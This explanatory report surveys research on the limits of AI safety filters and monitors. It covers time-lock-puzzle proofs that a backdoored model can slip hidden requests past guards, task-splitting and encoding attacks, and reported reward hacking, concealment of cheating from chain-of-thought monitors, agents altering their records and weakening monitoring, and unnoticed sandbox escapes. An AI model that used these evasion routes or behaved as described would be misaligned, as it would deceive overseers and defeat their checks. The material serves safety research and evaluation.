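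With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, $n=77$. The solver squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, and ends at 16. The maker divides $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by $(p-1)(q-1)=60$, gets a remainder of 4, and computes only $2^4=16$. With primes of realistic size and a billion steps, the solver still needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs a few thousand multiplications. Extra processors don't help the solver, because each squaring needs the previous result.

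The attacker encrypts the harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then processes the puzzle and the encrypted request so that together they look like random digits. A language model normally uses random digits to choose each word it writes, so the attacker has one write a prompt using these digits instead. The result reads like an innocent prompt. Anyone who knows which language model wrote it can recover the digits from the words, but only someone with time to solve the puzzle can read the request.

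In the exact statement, $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets the size of the cryptographic numbers. $M$ is any language model that takes time proportional to $t$ for each word fragment. $G$ is any fast generator of innocent prompts that are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and $S$ is a set of harmful prompts that makes up a tiny share of all strings of the same length. If repeated squaring has no shortcut, there is a constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every $M$, $G$ and $S$, there exist a prompt generator $G'$ and a model $M'$, not much slower than $G$ and $M$, with three properties:

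- For every harmful prompt $m$ in $S$, $M'$ answers a prompt from $G'(m)$ almost exactly as $M$ would answer $m$ itself.
- On prompts from $G$, $M'$ behaves identically to $M$, except with a probability that shrinks like a power of $1/\lambda$.
- No filter that runs in time $o(t^{\varepsilon})$, meaning much less than $t^{\varepsilon}$ when $t$ is large, can distinguish prompts from $G'(m)$ from prompts from $G$, except with an advantage $\delta$ that also shrinks like a power of $1/\lambda$.

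The last property ties the filter's bypass rate to its false-positive rate. A filter that flags a share $\alpha$ of innocent prompts can flag at most $\alpha+\delta$ of the hidden ones, so

$$\text{bypass rate} \geq 1-\alpha-\delta$$

A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would therefore miss about 99.95% of these attacks.

The assumption about squaring fails if someone can factor $n$ quickly. It apparently still held in early December 2026, after AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not name the affected algorithms. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), computer scientist Steven Bellovin inferred that AI had made no progress on factoring, because the US National Security Agency still accepts RSA, a cipher that is secure only if factoring is hard. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA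 Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advising people to assume that RSA is affected. Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic's new attack on some lattice problems needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

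### How much weaker, and which models?

The proof works only if the filter has less computing time than the model. A filter with as much time could solve the puzzle, read the request and flag it.

The theorem requires a very large gap between the filter's running time and the model's. The proof doesn't fix a value for $\varepsilon$, but suppose it is one half and the model takes a trillion steps. The theorem then covers only filters that take far fewer than a million steps, whereas a guard with 1% of the model's computing power takes ten billion. Ball, Gluch and colleagues have a smaller gap in mind in the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), where they point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters and the models behind such guards are much larger. If squaring has no shortcut at all, as cryptographers believe, a long enough puzzle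 should also defeat a guard with 1% of the model's time, but that assumption is stronger than the one the formal theorem needs.

A more important limit is that Ball and colleagues construct $M'$ for the proof, and no one has deployed it. They add a hidden mode to $M$, in which it looks for a puzzle in every prompt and obeys whatever it finds inside. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make this limit explicit in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk by Greg Gluch, who co-authored the theorem. Every honest model has a malicious replacement that defeats the filter, but this does not establish that an attacker can jailbreak a particular, honestly trained model.

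The theorem therefore matters most to someone who must filter a model they cannot inspect, such as a regulator or a customer. Testing $M'$ on ordinary prompts would almost never reveal the hidden mode. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside body needs a filter that works on every model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule a filter out. The result is less of a concern for a company that guards its own model, provided it knows how the model was made.

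Ball and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that $M'$ behaves in a contrived way, but they argue that real models have similar weaknesses. They tested 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two small guards. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts, and between 66% and 88% when the researchers put them into simple codes. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts and at most 92% of the coded ones. These bypass rates are for static attacks, and they only weakly support the theorem. A few lines of software can undo such codes instantly, so the guards had enough computing time to read the prompts but lacked the right training or tools.

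### Filters that read the answer or rewrite the prompt

An output filter could still catch the attack in the first theorem, because $M'$ answers in plain words. In a separate theorem about output filters, Ball and colleagues proved that for every model $M$, there are a model $M'$ and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful answers of $M'$ from harmless answers of $M$. Here $M'$ hides the puzzle in its own answer, and the harm appears only after somebody solves it.

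In this case, the filter can have more computing power than the model. The gap that matters is between the filter, which has to decide before the user sees the answer, and the user, who can then work on it for a week. In the formal version, the puzzle takes so long that no user could solve it either. Ball and colleagues note that a shorter puzzle also works, but only against a filter that decides correspondingly faster.

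The theorem also lets the prover choose the measure of harm, so it doesn't establish that weapon instructions in plain words are hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to see. Their example of the hard case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

Some defences, such as AttriGuard, rewrite suspicious text instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues used watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as coming from a particular model, to extend their result to these defences. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, a hidden request can survive the same edits. No known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that rewrites prompts very freely, though freer rewriting is more likely to change what an honest user asked for.

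### Programs nobody can judge and answers in disguise

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already argued, without relying on a gap in computing power, that perfect filtering is impossible. Their first argument is about chatbots that write software. A filter for malicious code has to decide what a program will do, and Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for this. Formally, let $L(M)$ be the set of inputs that a program $M$ accepts. For any rule that permits some such sets and forbids others, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether $L(M)$ is permitted.

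The proof shows that a perfect filter would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. For any program $A$, someone can write a second program that runs $A$ and then deletes the user's files. The second program is harmful only if $A$ eventually stops. A filter that always judged it correctly would therefore also determine whether $A$ stops, and no algorithm can do that for every $A$.

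Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify. Such a filter would never pass a harmful program, but it would refuse many useful ones.

Their second argument covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user may know how to undo a code the filter doesn't know, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden when encoded. Let $\Sigma^n$ be all texts of up to $n$ word fragments and $P$ the permitted ones. Then

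$$P=\emptyset \quad\text{or}\quad P=\Sigma^n$$

so the filter must block everything or allow everything. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the second into the first. The permitted text might therefore be the forbidden one in disguise, and by the third assumption the filter has to block it.

The third assumption is very demanding. It would forbid a birthday greeting because someone might have agreed on a code in which it stands for weapon instructions. But a user who already had a code made for those instructions would learn nothing from the greeting. A general-purpose code avoids this problem but usually produces gibberish, which a filter can refuse. Ball and colleagues' construction is stronger because its output looks ordinary and the user and the model need no shared secret.

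The user also has to describe the code to the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this impossibility result does not cover filters that read the input and the output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### Forbidden answers from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument would defeat even a filter that judged every message correctly. Suppose a forbidden text $w$ consists of parts $e_1,\dots,e_n$ put together according to a plan $S$:

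$$w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

If a harmful task can be split into harmless parts, a user can request each part in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. For example, many malicious programs consist of functions that also appear in ordinary software. The filter makes no mistake in allowing these requests, because they are harmless without the plan, which never appears in any of the conversations.

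Even if a system can give only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user might be able to have the model spell out a forbidden page in binary, one digit per conversation. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations. An input filter could flag the instructions, and an operator who looked across conversations would notice the volume.

The main practical limit on splitting a task is that the user needs to know the plan. Someone who asks for the individual letters of a recipe has to know the recipe already. Splitting therefore helps an expert who wants to save time much more than a novice who doesn't know which steps are missing. Novices are the people Anthropic's classifiers mainly aim to stop. An agent's tools could weaken this limit. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a tool might combine harmless outputs into a harmful action even if the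 user could not.

### A guard as capable as the model

The time-lock theorem doesn't apply to a guard with as much computing time as the model. The guard doesn't have to be as intelligent as the model, because solving the puzzle takes only time and arithmetic. It could run alongside the model and hold back the answer until the guard had finished. This would add little delay, but it would prevent the service from showing text as the model writes it.

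The bigger drawback of a guard that matches the model is the compute it needs. Anthropic's latest published classifiers use about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, so a matching guard would need about 100 times as much as they do. Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that resources for safety must match or exceed resources for capability. That goes further than their proof, which is about the worst-case time a filter spends on each prompt, not how a company should divide its budget.

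Marinov and Fitzgerald doubt that a guard equal to the model would solve the problem, for two reasons. If the guard could do everything the model does, the operator could use the guard and drop the untrusted model. The guard would also need to be aligned, which is the original problem. According to Ball and colleagues, the same difficulty affects a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to use an AI without goals of its own as a guardrail for AI agents, since Bengio and his colleagues accept that the guardrail must match the intelligence of the system it oversees. These objections are weaker when the guard matches the model only in computing time. A developer can train and test a guard for one narrow judgment, and an attacker then has to get past both the guard and the model.

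Ball and colleagues also proved versions of their theorem in which the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a request to it. A model might have such a key if someone had tampered with its training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no practical filter) can detect the hidden requests in these cases, so giving the filter more computing power does not help.

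A guard with access to the model's internals may close the gap with less compute. $M'$ has to decode the hidden request before it can act on it, so a probe that reads its activations could examine the decoded request without solving the puzzle. Neither group's theorems about external filters cover this kind of guard, so they neither rule it out nor guarantee that it would work, and a probe can also make mistakes.

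### Worst cases and typical ones

To prove that no filter is perfect, a theorem only has to show that every filter fails at least once. Suppose a guard missed one harmful prompt in a trillion, and an attacker could do no better than try prompts at random. If each query cost 0.05 cents, as it did when UK AISI attacked Anthropic's classifiers, the attacker would spend about $500 million on average to find a prompt that worked. The guard would be imperfect but very useful. Similarly, no program can detect every virus, but people run antivirus software because it stops most of the viruses they are likely to encounter.

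The theorems consider different worst cases. Rice's theorem guarantees that, for any given filter, some programs defeat it, but it doesn't establish how common those programs are or how hard they are to write. In Ball and colleagues' first theorem, the harmful prompts take little computation to make, and the worst case is a model that helps the attacker. An attacker facing an honest model gets no such help and has to search for the guard's mistakes.

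The theorems also don't explain why today's guards fail. The searches that beat them found errors the guards had learned in training, without solving puzzles or relying on undecidable programs. Developers have already made such errors much harder to find, and the theory sets no limit on further progress except that no guard can be perfect.

Splitting a task into harmless parts is the exception, because it needs neither a malicious model nor a rare input. The attackers in the logs Talos collected were already doing this.

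## Do these results carry over to AI monitors that watch AI agents?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people and programs attacking guards from outside. A monitor may instead face an agent that misbehaves on its own, such as a coding agent that rigs its tests so that unfinished work passes. Such an agent usually gets fewer attempts than an outside attacker and learns less from each, and a single alarm can end its run. A monitor with a given bypass rate should therefore do better against this agent than against an outside attacker. But training the agent against the monitor can cancel the monitor's advantages, and newer models leave monitors less evidence to judge.

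### The same bypass rate against two opponents

| | Outside attacker | Misbehaving agent in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input | The attacker writes the text that the guard reads | The user sets the task, and the agent produces the actions and reasoning that the monitor reads |
| Attempts | Hundreds of thousands, if the accounts survive | Often one per task, though many copies may be running |
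| Feedback | At least a flag or an answer every time | Often none if the monitor reviews the record afterwards, or a refusal if it blocks actions |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A fraction of a cent, and perhaps an account | An investigation, after which the developer can stop or retrain every copy |

Suppose a monitor misses one harmful attempt in ten, at random. An outsider who can make 100 attempts will almost certainly get at least one past it. An agent that tries once will succeed 10% of the time and trigger an alarm the other 90%. If its plan needs three suspicious steps, it will get all three past the monitor only once in 1,000 tries. Real misses aren't random, though, and a monitor that misses the first step of a plan will probably miss the next one too.

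Many copies of an agent can make many attempts between them. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day, one in 10,000 includes a harmful attempt, and the monitor catches 90 of these 100 attempts. The company should soon notice that something is wrong, but with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 90 real alarms would be mixed in with about 1,000 false ones. And even if the company does notice, it can't undo any irreversible harm from the 10 attempts that the monitor missed.

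The lack of feedback probably helps the monitor most. An agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can't run the kind of search that beat Anthropic's classifiers, but it may still know something about monitors in general. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) expects widely used models to come across descriptions of ways to disguise reasoning, including in research papers.

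Control over the input is more evenly divided when a monitor watches an agent. A monitor that sees the agent's actions can judge directly whether they are harmful, but the agent also produces much of the record that the monitor relies on. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), a METR article, recommends treating an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and protecting the software that records and displays them as security-critical. Outsiders can also influence the record by planting text in a page that the agent reads. The theorem about time-lock puzzles is more relevant to agent monitors too, because it assumes a model that works against its filter.

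So far, agents have made little use of this control. Rein notes that the agents in recent incidents, some of which hacked other companies, left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. In one case at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took about another two and a half hours.

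### Training as a search

An agent in training is much more like an outside attacker, because reinforcement learning follows the same loop as an automated attack. The agent makes many attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that score well. A training run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 attempts per step includes a million attempts, more than the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's search. Unlike an outside attacker, the agent doesn't risk being banned for failed attempts.

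Whether this wears down a monitor depends on what the score includes. Models in training often learn to cheat, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. An obvious remedy is to have a monitor look for cheating and subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda m$$

Here $m$ is the monitor's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An agent can avoid the penalty by working honestly, but also by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

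Take a model that cheats and, 95% of the time, mentions the cheating in its reasoning. The monitor catches 95% of the cheating that the model mentions but only 20% of the rest. Suppose a flagged attempt earns nothing, and each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it earns the reward. Among the cheating attempts, the results are:

| | Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention | Cheating that the monitor misses |
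|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 9% |
| After one round | 46% | 39% |
| After two rounds | 93% | 75% |

The model doesn't have to plan any of this. The monitor's own misses decide which behaviour the training strengthens.

The penalty also favours honest work. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time and unmentioned cheating gets past the monitor 80% of the time, honest attempts earn more reward, and training moves the model towards honesty. If honest attempts at a harder task succeed only 30% of the time, unmentioned cheating earns more. A penalty is therefore most likely to backfire on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly.

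Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that this can happen to a real reasoning model. They used a monitor to read the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning and penalised the model for what the monitor found. The model learned to hide its intent while continuing to cheat. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, summarise the danger as suppressing the visible evidence faster than the behaviour.

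In Zhou and Tao's own experiments on a model with eight billion parameters, a low monitor score after such training was a poor guide to how often the model cheated. Across runs with the same settings and a typical score of zero, the model ended up cheating in anywhere from about a tenth to more than nine tenths of its answers. Only a separate test of the code, which wasn't part of the reward, could tell these runs apart. Zhou and Tao ran just three repetitions per monitor, on tasks that made cheating easy, so the results don't establish how often this would happen elsewhere.

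Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the reward excludes the chain of thought. Zhou and Tao cite research in which scoring only the model's output had this effect, and the effect spread to other tasks.

### Why developers should not train against monitors

An agent trained to satisfy a monitor may behave better or may only look better to that monitor, and its developer can no longer use the monitor to tell which. This is why researchers advise against using monitors in training, especially those that read the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Baker co-wrote, says this kind of monitoring may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

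The advice concerns the agent's training, so a developer can still retrain the monitor on cases it missed, as guard developers do with successful jailbreaks. A developer who discovers cheating can also fix the tests that allowed it, which removes the reason to cheat without rewarding the agent for not being flagged.

Schulz explains why the amount of training matters. Earlier tests gave models more and more help in hiding their reasoning from a monitor, and enough reinforcement learning defeated the monitor completely. Nobody can yet compare the pressure in such a test with that in an ordinary training run, so a developer can't calculate how much training is safe.

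Grading the chain of thought a small amount during training may do little damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally done this with some of its models, and concluded that it probably did not substantially affect how well monitors could read their reasoning. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

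There may also be good reasons to train a model on its reasoning. Process supervision, for example, rewards a model for sound intermediate steps as well as correct answers. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says this might be the right approach even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. A developer would then need other evidence to make up for the weaker monitoring.

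Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training a model's reasoning without using a monitor at all. They reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. If $X$ is the request, $C$ the chain of thought and $Y$ the output, one way to write this is as the mutual information

$$I(C;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model complies with a certain request half the time and refuses it half the time. Before reading the reasoning, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about what it will do. Reasoning that settles the question is worth one bit, and generic filler is worth nothing.

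Bakker and Anwar tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the method also made unsafe responses easier to predict. The results are encouraging, but mutual information doesn't by itself require reasoning that people can read, because reasoning in a private code could be just as informative about the output.

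### What models can do without writing it down

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can work well even if the model's reasoning is sometimes misleading. Schulz draws on a distinction between reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer and reasoning that it writes to justify an answer it could have reached anyway. A model can't leave out steps it needs as easily as it can leave things out of a justification, because its answer depends on those steps.

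Schulz turns this into an argument that a developer could use to show that a system is safe. The developer first shows that the model can't carry out a particular dangerous task without writing down its reasoning, and then that a monitor would notice that reasoning. If both claims hold, the monitor only has to detect the reasoning that the task requires, not every hidden thought.

UK AISI's December 2026 evidence weakens both claims. In May 2026, the institute published a report on how oversight was likely to erode. Taylor and colleagues then tracked several properties that monitors depend on while testing new models before release. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. Most of the figures below come from a Chinese news report on their study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

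The researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't check steps the model never writes down, so it might now miss a wider range of tasks.

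This doesn't mean that Astra could plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage unseen, because mathematics problems are short and self-contained, whereas sabotage in a company's systems might involve many steps and surprises. A developer would have to test the model on the dangerous task itself. Schulz points out that such tests can overstate what a model can do without written reasoning, since it may use its visible answer as scratch paper. They can also understate it, because some models reason better when they can produce meaningless filler words first.

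Taylor and colleagues also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a model follows the instruction in 99% of 100-word passages, and its slips are independent, it has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 words without one. Over 30,000 words, its chance is

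$$0.99^{300}\approx 5\%$$

This also fits the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

In March 2026, OpenAI had found very little of this control in 13 reasoning models. The models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often failed even after noting in their reasoning that they were failing. UK AISI used a different test, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how quickly this control is changing. Models in both tests were told to control their reasoning, so the results don't show how often they would do so unprompted.

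Models also increasingly notice tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or change its behaviour. But if a developer measures a monitor's bypass rate only in tests that the model recognises, the rate in real use may differ.

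The companies' own reports support this. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for Astra. Some of OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggested that models might be getting both safer and harder to monitor.

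### Where the decline comes from

Developers can reduce monitorability without training against a monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how two abilities that make monitoring harder change across the stages of building a model: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains.

The ability to reason without writing improved as the base model got better at predicting text. Developers measure such predictions by perplexity. For a text of $N$ word fragments $w_1,\dots,w_N$, it is

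$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity is better, and lowering it is the direct aim of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some changes to the network's design also improved reasoning without writing.

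Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could each increase control over the reasoning text. Developers rely on both to make models more capable.

OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without doing so, and it may have no reason to leave something out even when it can. Even so, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

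draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post, gathered evidence for the link with perplexity and asked all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The post also mentions a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers several times. Such a network can do more computation before it writes each word. If the report is correct, it may help to explain the jump from 6 minutes to 40, though a correlation across models can't separate the effect of the design from that of better pretraining.

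A guard's operator can slow an outside attacker by banning accounts or hiding scores, but those measures don't help when ordinary progress in models reduces the evidence available to a monitor. The developer then has to choose between a more capable model and one that is easier to monitor, or find other evidence, such as the agent's actions and internal activations.

### What monitors still catch

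In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, the first author of UK AISI's study, called oversight "not great, not terrible" in a personal assessment. Taylor thought people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but warned that this might become harder.

By December, monitors that saw only actions were missing more. UK AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the least protected one, 45% of attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its usual safeguards off succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model from an undisclosed developer got out unnoticed in 32% of its attempts.

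The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions, so UK AISI still considers monitors useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own, and expects that monitors that see only actions or written reasoning will reliably catch a smaller range of misbehaviour.

A monitor's measured bypass rate can vary widely with how testers prepare the attacks. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that a retired monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending only on this preparation.

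Anthropic's safety argument rests partly on monitors. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes automated review of its agents' records after the fact, as well as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions. Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe arising from most internal uses of its models if the misalignment is already known to the company or appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has undetected misalignment in all situations.

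In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

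METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection weakens as models become more capable, and safety depends more on the monitors.

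### When the monitor is the weaker model

How well a monitor can make up the difference depends partly on its own ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

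$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A general gap of 400 points means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times in 11. At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates for the overseer:

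| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

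The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, while stronger opponents did about as well as weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more, because stronger models wrote more faults that worked. They were no better at disguising those faults, which suggests that skill at a task and skill at hiding can grow at different rates.

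The estimates in the table already assume the best use of a chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model stronger still. Every check has to succeed. Suppose the total gap is $D$ points, the chain has $n$ equal steps, and the overseer has an advantage of $A$ points over an opponent of equal general ability. If both sides gain equally from greater ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

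$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

With $D=800$ and an overseer's advantage of $A=400$, a single check succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of two 25%, and a chain of four 33%. A chain of eight succeeds only 27% of the time, because more checks can fail. Without the overseer's advantage ($A=0$), one check succeeds 1% of the time and two checks do slightly worse. Intermediate overseers therefore help only if the task already gives the overseer an advantage.

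These percentages are poor predictions of how well real monitors will perform. Engels and colleagues used simple games and told the models to misbehave, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They also treated the steps of a chain as independent, although an error in checking one model could affect every later step. Real monitors probably also need an advantage from the task or from their evidence, such as access to the agent's reasoning, to make up for being less capable than the agent.

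Companies can currently keep the gap between agent and monitor small. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. The gap grows if a company uses a smaller monitor to save money, or trusts only an older model to watch its newest one. Having the newest model watch copies of itself closes the gap, but whatever causes the agent to misbehave may then also affect the monitor.

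## How should robustness be tested and reported?

A low bypass rate can come from a strong guard, a weak attack or a way of counting bypasses that favours the guard. Readers can tell these apart only if the testers describe the attacker and the scoring as carefully as the result.

### Two reports on one guard

Suppose two teams test the same imaginary guard in front of the same chatbot.

| | Misleading report | Informative report |
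|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Not stated | Knows the guard's design but not its parameters |
| Feedback | Not stated | Learns whether each attempt was flagged and sees any reply |
| Query budget | One try with each of 5,000 published jailbreaks | Up to 1,000 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests |
| What counts as success | The guard does not flag the input | The chatbot gives a usable answer, confirmed by a person |
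| False-positive rate | Not stated | 0.5% at the threshold used in the attack test |
| Result | "Blocks 99.2% of attacks" | Attacker gets answers to 2% of requests after 1 attempt, 12% after 10, 38% after 100 and 66% after 1,000 |

Both reports are true, but the 99.2% applies to people who copy old jailbreaks and give up after one try, while the curve applies to someone who keeps working on a request. An operator can read the curve at the number of attempts its own account limits would allow.

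The second team broke 33 of the 50 requests, but it made about 25,000 attempts in total, so it could also have reported the flattering figure that 99.9% of attempts failed. A report therefore has to say whether a percentage counts attempts or requests. It should also give the sample size, because with only 50 requests the true share of requests broken could be anywhere from about 52% to 78%.

The false-positive rate has to be measured at the same threshold as the bypass rate. If a developer quoted the best figure from each of two thresholds, the pair would describe performance that the guard doesn't achieve at either one.

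For an agent, the equivalent of a false positive is often an unfinished task. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) measured both attack success and task completion for several defences against prompt injection. On an agent running Google's Gemma 4 12B, a newer version of PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%, partly because this defence deletes the whole of any tool output it flags.

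A defence can also damage abilities that the security test doesn't measure. When Dhouib and colleagues trained another model for longer with an existing defence, its attack success rate fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but its score on a test of short Python programs fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Anyone comparing the two versions by attack success rate alone would have chosen the one trained for longer and missed its loss of programming ability.

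Public comparisons now cover parts of this list. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't rank first by refusing everything. FAR.AI reports what a reliable jailbreak costs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that an attacker breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. That figure doesn't show how quickly the chance would rise with more attempts.

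### When the attack fails

Dhouib and colleagues' defence, RAISED, trains a model to act on a tool output containing an injection as if the injection were absent. It did very well against static attacks. On the Gemma agent, the attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed 83.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 84.5%.

Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, a published method that optimises injections against a particular target. For most combinations of model and defence, its reward stayed at exactly zero, so the reward couldn't be used to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The researchers left the runs out of their results, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and limited their claims to static attacks. Many papers would have reported an attack success rate of 0% under adaptive attack.

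If an attacker earns zero reward, the defence may be strong, but the attacking model may also have started out too weak, the budget may have been too small, or the software may have had a bug. Yin and colleagues' attacker, for example, made no progress against GPT-5.6-Terra until it had trained against easier models.

When an attack fails, testers can rule out some explanations by running it on a target they know is weak, such as the same agent without the defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended agent is not evidence that the defence works. If it easily beats the weak target but fails against the defended one, the defence has at least stopped a working attack. Testers still have to adapt the attack to the defence, since an attack that works on an undefended model may not be designed to get past a guard.

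### No successes in n attempts

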